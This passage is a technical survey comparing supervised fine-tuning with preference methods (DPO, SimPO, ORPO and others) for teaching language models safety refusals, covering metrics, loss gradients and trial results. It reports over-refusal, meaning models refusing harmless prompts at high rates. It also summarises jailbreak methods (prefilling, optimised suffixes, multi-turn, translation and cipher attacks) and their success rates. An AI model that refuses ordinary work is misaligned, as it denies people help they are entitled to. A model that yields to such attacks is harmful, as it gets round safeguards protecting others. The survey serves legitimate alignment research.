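# Preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning for safety refusals: effects on refusal rates, output diversity and model internals

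## How models are taught to refuse and how the result is measured

A safety refusal is an answer in which a language model declines to help because the help could cause harm. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. It does not reliably teach them to refuse, so developers train them further on a far smaller collection of requests and answers. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals, token by token, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour one answer over another, such as a refusal over a harmful reply. Many developers use both, so the practical question is what each method contributes and what side effects it has.

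The usual order is pretraining, then SFT, then preference optimisation. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly this sequence. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring program or second model rewards the better ones. Some researchers depart from the usual order by applying a preference method straight to a pretrained model, and one method, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), combines the preference step with SFT.

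### What the model sees in training

Two requests that share a verb make the difference between the methods concrete. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, a set of test questions for over-cautious models, pair "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A Python process is a running computer program, and ending one is a routine chore. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" will refuse both. The training examples for the two requests would look like this:

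| Method | "How do I kill a person?" | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answer to imitate: a refusal | Answer to imitate: the commands that end the process |
| Preference optimisation | Chosen: a refusal. Rejected: a reply that explains how | Chosen: the commands. Rejected: a refusal, or a less useful set of commands |

Safety instruction tuning is SFT on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a refusal share of about 5% as often enough, and in their own runs they combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful requests and refusals.

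The ordinary instructions help keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. As a diagnostic, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, left them out and trained five models on refusals alone. Three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps (320 examples), and the other two reached that level within thirty.

A preference pair holds one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Unlike an SFT example, it includes an answer the model should not give. For a harmful request, the rejected answer is the harmful reply. For a harmless request, it can be either a lower-ranked helpful answer or a refusal, and Zbib and colleagues built both versions. Only the version with refusals directly marks refusing a harmless request as a mistake. SFT can teach this only by training the model on more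 harmless requests with proper answers.

Some preference methods also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of them, measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen answer compared with that copy. Reference-free methods, such as ORPO and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), use only the probabilities that the model currently gives to the two answers. This saves memory but removes an explicit tie to the starting model, so the side effects of these methods deserve a closer look.

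### Counting refusals

The harmful-prompt refusal rate, H, is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. The benign refusal rate, B, is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and a high B is called over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, often disguised ones, to which the model gives a harmful answer.

None of these measures is enough on its own. A model that refuses everything has perfect scores on H (100%) and attack success rate (zero), but its B is also 100%, so it is useless. A model that never refuses has the ideal B of zero, but its H is zero too. Real models have come fairly close to both extremes. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 99.5% of their unsafe prompts, but also fully refused 38% of their safe ones and partially refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model answered nearly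 all the safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

The refusal rate on harmful prompts (H) and the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble them (B) tend to move together. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless lookalikes. Lu and colleagues found that both kinds of refusal also rose together within single training runs. A report that a method raised H by twenty points is therefore of little use unless it also gives B.

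Attack success rate also differs from 100% minus H, because a response can fail to refuse without being harmful or enabling. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 responses to harmful prompts that contained no effective refusal, and 25 were harmful or enabling. Nine mixed refusal language with leaked content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. Counting all 44 as successful attacks would have overstated the number of harmful or enabling responses by 76%.

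### Refusing more and discriminating better

Signal detection theory offers a way to read H and B together. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, traces it to psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where researchers needed to separate how well an observer perceives a faint signal from how ready the observer is to report one. The application to refusals supposes that every prompt produces some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals of every kind. Only a wider gap between the evidence from harmful prompts and the evidence from harmless ones improves the model's refusal discrimination. The measure of that gap is

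d' = z(H) − z(B)

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries two training recipes on the same model.

| Model | H | B | z(H) | z(B) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
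| After recipe one | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| After recipe two | 97.7% | 15.9% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Both recipes produce the same H. Recipe one does so by moving the threshold, which leaves its model no better than before at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while recipe two improves discrimination. Subtracting B from H would be misleading here. Under recipe one the difference falls from 68 points to 48, which suggests that discrimination got worse, although on this account it did not change.

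The pattern in recipe one does occur, at least when instructions rather than training change the model's behaviour. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on the same questions with increasingly explicit system prompts. They measured d' and the criterion, which is the position of the threshold. A lower criterion means that a model refuses more readily. Moving from vague prompts to explicit ones with a fallback rule lowered the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.363. Average d' went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. d' varied much more between models than between prompts.

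The formula assumes that the evidence from harmful prompts and the evidence from harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the evidence from harmful prompts varies more, d' will change with the threshold even when discrimination does not. One pair of H and B per model is not enough to check this assumption. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth handle them with a standard correction that adds half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total. With this correction, a model that refuses all 450 XSTest prompts gets a d' of about −0.07, close to the zero expected when a model does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

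The value of d' depends on the test prompts, because near-miss prompts are harder to sort than obvious ones. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated their analysis on matched subsets of questions, the absolute values changed. Values of d' from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same prompts and the same judge.

### The tests and the judges

XSTest and OR-Bench are two prompt sets that recur in this literature. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe contrasts, all short and in English. It has become easy, as Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B already handled nearly all of the safe prompts. Their own OR-Bench contains 80,000 safe prompts, which they made by having a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones, and 600 toxic prompts. It also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because several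 leading models refused them, so a high refusal rate on this subset does not mean a high rate of refusing safe prompts in ordinary use.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts with a scoring method. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer is scored on how specific and convincing it is. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains both harmful and harmless prompts, some asked directly and some phrased elaborately like jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). WildJailbreak was built for training, but others have since taken test prompts from it. These tests are still in use, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares supervised, preference and reinforcement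 methods, uses three of the four.

A person or an automated method then has to decide which responses count as refusals or as harmful. The simplest method is string matching, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It works fairly well for counting refusals of harmless prompts. On samples from OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues found that its results were within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's for one model and 1.2 for another. But it can misclassify expressions of sympathy. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the string matcher of Röttger and colleagues counted the answer as a refusal.

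String matching is close to useless for measuring attack success, because it counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that string matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a little-used language. These attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to string matching, but 2.7% according to a model grader that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. On one of the tested models, most of the responses they reviewed were just the request translated back into English.

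The alternative is a classifier model, which reads the response and labels it. It handles varied wording but fails on unfamiliar text. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice science questions until it answered even safety prompts with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Such errors can distort comparisons of training methods, because a method that makes a model less fluent can appear to have made it less safe.

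Classifiers also make errors that do not cancel out. Zbib and colleagues had two annotators check 300 responses and found that their classifier was right in 88.7% of cases. On the balanced part of that sample, the classifier's labels gave H = 82.0% and B = 16.7%, while the human labels gave H = 76.7% and B = 23.3%. By the formula above, d' is about 1.9 with the classifier's labels and 1.5 with the human labels. The classifier therefore overstated how well the models discriminated, by a margin as large as many of the differences that researchers want to detect.

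Scores reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things, because papers may use different judges. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, for example, reports StrongREJECT results judged with Llama Guard instead of the scoring method that Souly and colleagues designed.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Comparisons of SFT with preference optimisation cover three outcomes. The first is refusals, measured as above. The second is output diversity, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. The third is the model's internals, meaning the activations (intermediate numbers) it computes while producing an answer.

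The main problem in comparing these methods is that researchers often change the data along with the method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) set out to compare SFT with ORPO on matched data. For SFT they used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions with human labels. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts against the original collection, which gave them a training set of 11,179 prompts. The two models were therefore trained on different numbers of prompts in different mixtures, and the runs on refusals alone show that the mixture by itself can determine how much a model refuses. They also used Llama Guard to count attack successes and string matching to count over-refusals, so the two rates are subject to different measurement errors.

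The two methods can't use identical training data, because preference optimisation needs rejected answers and SFT doesn't use them. The closest to a fair comparison is to give both methods the same prompts and use the chosen answers as the SFT examples. When preference optimisation follows SFT, the preference-trained model has also had more training, so it should be compared with a model that received the same amount of additional SFT. Few studies include this comparison.

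## What each loss function rewards

SFT and preference optimisation cannot share identical training data, but their loss functions show what each method does with the same pair of answers. A loss function is a formula that turns the probabilities a model gives to a training example into a single number. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that reduce this number, so each method encourages anything that lowers its loss, whether or not the developer intended it.

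In the formulas, y⁺ is the chosen answer to a prompt, y⁻ is the rejected answer, and |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The model being trained assigns probability π(y) to a whole answer y, given the prompt. This is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so its natural logarithm, log π(y), is a sum with one negative term per token and is nearly always lower for long answers than for short ones. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

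### The four formulas

SFT uses the chosen answer alone:

SFT loss = −log π(y⁺)

The SFT loss falls whenever the example answer becomes more likely, and it does not include the rejected answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies from a collection of paired dialogues. Both the chosen and rejected replies became more likely, and some rejected replies ended up more likely than the chosen ones. A refusal and a harmful answer have less in common than two chatty replies, and making the first word of a refusal more likely does make other words less likely at that position. But SFT on plain refusals never trains the model at positions inside a harmful answer, which matters when an attacker supplies the opening words.

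DPO compares the two answers with each other and with the reference model, whose probabilities are written π₀:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The constant β sets the scale, and 0.1 is a common value. Because the reference model is frozen, its two terms combine into a fixed number for each pair, equal to β times the chosen answer's initial lead over the rejected one in log-probability. The loss falls as training increases that lead. The formula doesn't keep either answer's probability near its starting value, so DPO ties the trained model to the starting model less closely than the word "reference" suggests.

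Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and made two other changes:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ )

Dividing by length turns each summed log-probability into an average per token. The constant γ is a fixed margin, and the loss stays high until the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by more than γ. In the SimPO paper's experiments, good settings were a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of roughly 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO argues for dropping the reference model because a model doesn't use one when it writes an answer. It also found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly relative to the reference, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability.

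ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a preference term:

ORPO loss = −log P(y⁺) − λ log σ( log[odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻)] )

P(y) is e raised to the average log-probability per token, so it is a typical token probability for the answer, and odds(y) is P(y)/(1 − P(y)). ORPO is therefore length-normalised too, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out in a comparison of preference losses, although Hong and colleagues do not present this as a main feature. The constant λ weights the preference term. Hong and colleagues used small values of 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2.

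### The same refusal under each loss

Suppose a harmful prompt has a 10-token refusal as the chosen answer and a 200-token harmful reply as the rejected one. The model gives the refusal a total log-probability of −12, or −1.2 per token, and the harmful reply −160, or −0.8 per token. The refusal is far more likely as a complete text because it is shorter, but the harmful reply's tokens are more likely on average.

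With β = 2 and γ = 1, the quantity inside SimPO's logistic function is 2(−1.2 + 0.8) − 1 = −1.8, and the loss is about 1.95. What the model learns from this depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, written ∇. Training moves the parameters against it. For SimPO,

∇ SimPO loss = −β s [ (1/|y⁺|) ∇log π(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|) ∇log π(y⁻) ]

where s = σ( (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) + γ ). The first term in the brackets makes the chosen answer more likely and the second makes the rejected answer less likely. The weight s scales both. It is close to 1 for pairs that the model ranks badly and close to 0 for pairs with a comfortable lead. Here it is σ(1.8), or about 0.86, so the pair teaches the model a good deal.

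Without length normalisation, the refusal's total log-probability would already exceed the harmful reply's by 148. The input to the logistic function would be 2 × 148 − 1 = 295, and both the loss and the weight would be practically zero. The model would therefore learn almost nothing from this pair, even though it gives the harmful reply a higher average probability per token. Pairs for harmless requests usually have a long helpful answer chosen over a short refusal. With the same numbers reversed, the unnormalised weight would be practically 1, so a developer who mixed both kinds of pair would be training almost entirely against refusals.

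When Meng and colleagues removed the length normalisation, the model learned poorly from pairs whose chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one, and it tended to write long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate of their Mistral base model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to zero instead lowered it to 16.8%. The effect of removing the normalisation could be larger in refusal training, because a refusal and a harmful reply differ more in length than the chosen and rejected answers in the ordinary chat data used here.

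SFT at the same point has a loss of 12, or 1.2 per token, and pushes each refusal token up with full weight. The harmful reply plays no part. DPO has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and so does every other pair at the start of DPO training, because the model and its reference are still identical. Its gradient is

∇ DPO loss = −β d [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ]

where d = σ( β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] ). The weight d begins at 0.5 however well or badly the model already ranks the pair. There is no division by length either, so each of the 200 harmful tokens receives as strong a push down as each of the 10 refusal tokens receives up. In SimPO a refusal token receives 20 times the push of a harmful token, which balances the difference in length. On a refusal pair, then, most of the DPO gradient's terms concern what not to write.

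For ORPO the typical token probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, and the odds are 0.43 and 0.82. The preference term comes to 1.06, and with λ = 0.1 the whole loss is 1.2 + 0.106, or about 1.31. The gradient of the preference term, before multiplying by λ, is

−δ [ ∇log P(y⁺)/(1 − P(y⁺)) − ∇log P(y⁻)/(1 − P(y⁻)) ]

with δ = 1/(1 + odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻)). (Hong and colleagues print it without the minus sign that their loss implies.) Adding the SFT part gives a push of about 1.09 on the refusal's average log-probability and 0.12 against the harmful reply's. SimPO's two pushes are equal by this measure, while ORPO's differ by a factor of nine. At such settings ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected answer.

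### When the refusal itself becomes less likely

Now suppose that training moves the averages to −1.5 for the refusal and −3.0 for the harmful reply. The refusal now has a clearly higher average, but its total log-probability has fallen from −12 to −15, so its chance of appearing word for word has dropped from about one in 163,000 to one in 3.3 million. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and it affects the losses very differently.

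| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, per token | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

The change is an almost complete success as measured by the DPO and SimPO losses, but a step backwards as measured by SFT and ORPO. With these numbers, ORPO's result would reverse if λ were above about 0.34, which is higher than any value Hong and colleagues used for their larger models. DPO's result is more surprising because DPO has a reference model. However, the reference model only sets the starting lead, which was 148, and the lead has since grown to 585.

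Whether such a shift does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, and if other refusals gain what this one loses, users will notice nothing. The formulas don't determine which responses gain it, since they contain only the two answers in the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the probability preferred answers lose during training can go to answers with the opposite meaning. They first used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Displacement occurred even in this simple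 setting, although earlier researchers had attributed it to long answers, large training sets or limited model capacity.

After reading a text, a model holds an internal vector called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, called the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels much of what the two vectors share, including whatever encodes negation. What remains may have little to do with "No", and any token whose vector aligns with it gets a higher score. The risk of promoting unintended tokens is therefore greater when the preferred and rejected answers are similar.

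For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for the similarity of a pair. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum along the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the angle brackets mean the inner product and the last term is the squared length of H⁺. CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity, and their theory links a higher score to a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. They tested this by training on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the ranking. The order of the sets by CHES matched the order by displacement exactly, whereas the number of edits separating the two texts predicted nothing useful.

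The paper's main experiment used DPO to train two models that already refused fairly well, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on unsafe prompts from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both were of the same type. Nothing in this training data was meant to make the models more helpful. On the 85% of prompts used for training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts.

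This happened because the models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As in the "No" and "Never" example, training on these full-length pairs moved probability from refusals to compliance. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained separately on pairs with two non-refusals. This is a practical hazard because developers often collect preference data by having a partly trained model write its own pairs.

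They tried three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, in a version corrected for length. This raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.
- They added an SFT term to the DPO loss. This prevented the fall, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
- They replaced the models' own answers with human-labelled answers from a varied set of models. The chosen answers then became more likely during training, and refusal rates did not fall.

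The second remedy is directly relevant to ORPO, which includes an SFT term, although the experiment used DPO. The third suggests that a plain pair of one refusal and one harmful answer is fairly safe. However, all the prompts were unsafe, so the experiment measured H but not B. The remedies may also have made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Razin and colleagues also did not run the refusal experiment with SimPO. However, Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's margin, γ, lowers the average log-probability of chosen answers and eventually spoils the output. This fits the formula, since a larger γ keeps the weight s high for longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that a model without a reference has more freedom to "collapse or drift" and lists the margin among the partial safeguards, but the γ experiment suggests that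 a larger margin adds to the risk.

Meng and colleagues found, however, that their SimPO models stayed reasonably close to the starting model, which they attributed to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They conceded that SimPO could still, in principle, reach a low loss while the model degenerates. Using a reference model did not guarantee stability in their experiments either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and to 49.8% after DPO, which uses a reference model, but only to 64.6% after ORPO. They attributed ORPO's smaller drop to its SFT term.

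### Two attempts to repair the gradient

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, analysed DPO's gradient for refusal training and found two faults. First, the push towards the refusal fades too early. Once the chosen answer's lead has grown by C, the weight d is at most about e^(−βC). In the worked example, with β = 0.1, the weight falls to 1% once the lead has grown by just 46. Lowering the average log-probability of 200 harmful tokens by 0.23 produces that growth, and makes each token about 20% less likely. DPO then almost stops training on the pair, whether or not the refusal has become more likely.

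The second fault is that DPO doesn't directly limit the probability of answers outside the training pairs. If training towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply also makes some third answer more likely, the refusal can lose probability to that answer, which is another form of displacement.

Their alternative, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), splits the task in two:

DOOR loss = −log π(y⁺ | prompt, first k tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) log σ( −β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

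The first part of the DOOR loss is SFT on refusals that follow the opening of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop partway through such an answer and refuse. The gradient that raises the refusal's probability keeps a weight of 1, however strongly the model already favours the refusal over the harmful answer. The second part lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

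Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using the same safety data mixed with ordinary instructions. SFT and DPO also received the examples with harmful openings, so DOOR had no data advantage in the main comparison. The table gives their Llama results in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A suffix attack (here GCG) adds a computer-optimised string to the prompt, and a multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages.

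| Method | Prefilling attack success | Suffix attack success | Multi-turn attack success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

SFT and DPO differed most under prefilling attacks, which fits the analysis because it concerns what a model does once a harmful answer has begun. These attacks succeeded a third as often after SFT with harmful openings as after DPO with the same openings, and on Gemma the success rates were 1.0% for SFT and 6.0% for DPO. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. But SFT alone accounts for most of DOOR's improvement, and DOOR's second part adds little. SFT and DPO performed about equally against suffix attacks,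 and neither helped Llama much against multi-turn attacks.

The last column is probably the refusal rate across all 450 XSTest prompts, not B, although Zhao and colleagues present it as over-refusal. A rate of 40.9% is impossible on the 250 safe prompts alone, since 102 refusals would give 40.8% and 103 would give 41.2%. It matches 184 refusals out of 450, and every other rate in the column also fits a total of 450. If the column does cover all the prompts, a perfect model would refuse only the 200 unsafe ones and score 44.4%. DPO's higher figure might then reflect more correct refusals, more mistaken ones or both, so the table cannot be used to show that DPO over-refuses.

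Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took a different course. They designed the gradient first and worked back to the loss:

Suan loss = −log σ( log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) + τ ) + β Σ log cosh( ½ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] )

The sum runs over the two answers. The first part resembles SimPO's loss, but the margin has the opposite sign. SimPO subtracts γ and so keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Suan adds τ, which they set to 1, and so eases off sooner, to avoid the over-training that they blame for over-refusal. The second part is zero when an answer has kept its starting probability and grows when the probability moves in either direction. Unlike DPO, it ties each answer to the reference separately. In the worked example, displacement would add about 220 times β to Suan's loss, nearly all of it because the harmful reply's probability falls steeply.

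The example also shows a weakness in Suan's formula, which uses total log-probabilities without dividing by length. The short refusal's total is already 148 higher, so the model would learn nothing from this pair through the preference part as written. Pairs with responses of similar length would not have this problem.

They tested eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on ordinary instructions and then training it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired answers labelled safe or unsafe. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO (a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed lead for the preferred answer) and the method introduced in *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). SafeDPO reorders pairs so that a safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one, drops pairs with two unsafe answers, and adds a margin only where one answer is safe and the other is not. Kim and colleagues prove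 that this margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

On average, DPO and SafeDPO gave the lowest attack success rates, but they refused more harmless prompts and wrote poorer answers. IPO preserved answer quality but improved safety little. Suan came close to DPO on safety without the increase in over-refusal or the drop in answer quality. On Gemma-2, the probability of the chosen answers fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan. The comparison gives Suan an advantage, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings for helpfulness, safety and over-refusal but left the other methods at their published defaults. They did not test SimPO or ORPO. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for anchoring each answer separately than for which loss is best.

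### What the losses imply for diversity

SFT rewards a model for giving each answer as often as it appears in the training examples. If answer y makes up a share q(y) of the examples for some type of prompt, the average loss is −Σ q(y) log π(y), which is lowest when the model's probability π(y) equals q(y) for every answer. If half the examples decline briefly and half add a helpline number, a model that minimises this loss does each half of the time. If every example uses the same sentence, the model does too. Its answers can therefore be no more diverse than the examples.

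A preference loss has no such target. It depends on the gap between two answers, not on how the remaining probability is divided among all the others. Even a reference-free loss does not require the model to concentrate probability on the chosen wording. If the refusal in the worked example becomes certain, with an average log-probability of 0, while the harmful reply stays at −0.8, SimPO's loss falls to 0.44. The loss is lower, at 0.13, in the displaced state, where the refusal became less likely. This is possible because the rejected answer's average log-probability can fall without limit, while the chosen answer's can never rise above 0. The loss permits concentration, but whether it happens depends on which answers outside the pair gain probability.

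A theoretical argument also supports the opposite prediction. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO in four steps from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for good answers and a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability across possible answers.

1. The model maximises the average of the reward r(y) plus α times its entropy. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to e^(r(y)/α).
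2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = α log π(y) + α log Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).
4. Substituting the reward makes the Z terms cancel, which leaves σ(α log π(y⁺) − α log π(y⁻)). This is SimPO without length normalisation or a margin.

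On this reading, SimPO should make two equally good refusals equally likely, which would favour variety. The corresponding solution for DPO makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β), so equally good refusals keep the proportions they had in the reference model. DPO would then preserve whatever variety was already there.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it describes the ideal solution when preferences cover all possible answers, whereas a real data set usually has two per prompt. The derivation uses an entropy bonus, but the final loss omits it, so the loss does not penalise a SimPO model for losing variety. Çağatan and Akgün also state that length normalisation and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from the theory. Length normalisation matters for refusals because, if α is divided by the length of each answer, the Z terms cancel only when both answers are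 equally long. They would not cancel for a 10-token refusal and a 200-token reply.

Their experiments offer little support for the optimistic reading. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using online reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of a reference model. The bonus did not reliably stop the models from exploiting flaws in the reward. For the smallest model, stable runs did about as well without the bonus, and entropy rose in the runs that went wrong, so high entropy can accompany bad text as well as varied text. These were single runs of online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers, while SimPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. They did not measure SimPO's diversity, and the theory does not settle whether SimPO raises or lowers it.

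### Predictions for trials

- The log-probability of the chosen refusals should rise under SFT and under ORPO with a small λ. Under SimPO and DPO it may fall even while the loss improves.
- Pairs of two refusals should lower H under SimPO as they do under DPO, and pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer should do so much less.
- ORPO with λ near 0.1 should produce refusal rates and diversity close to those of SFT on the same chosen answers.
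- Pairs in which a refusal of a harmless request is the rejected answer should lower B more than SFT on the same helpful answers.
- Under SFT, the variety of refusals should follow the variety of the examples. Under SimPO it should grow if the maximum-entropy reading holds in practice, and shrink if the missing anchor matters more.

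## Controlled trials of SimPO and ORPO against supervised fine-tuning

A fair test of these predictions would compare copies of one model trained by different methods on the same data. Researchers have rarely tested the reference-free methods this way for refusals. The most relevant trial compares ORPO with SFT on harmful requests. Two others also include SimPO, but their models learned to refuse questions that could not be answered from a picture, rather than harmful requests.

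### ORPO against SFT on harmful requests

For *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: plain SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO with λ = 0.1. In SFT with reasoning, each example answer begins with reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request is harmful. Each run updated all of the model's parameters over three passes through the data. The researchers describe all three starting models as base models, but they had to switch Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on or off, which suggests that it had already had some training beyond pretraining.

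They tested the models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 StrongREJECT prompts and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The StrongREJECT prompts came in seven forms with 60 prompts each, including direct requests, role play and text in a simple cipher. The table gives the rates in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and method | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest over-refusal |
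|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 65.5 (61.0–69.8) | 55.5 (53.3–57.6) | 6.0 (3.2–8.8) |
| Llama, SFT | 34.3 (31.2–40.5) | 47.8 (45.6–49.9) | 59.6 (54.0–65.2) |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 6.7 (4.5–9.0) | 45.3 (43.0–47.4) | 42.8 (36.8–48.8) |
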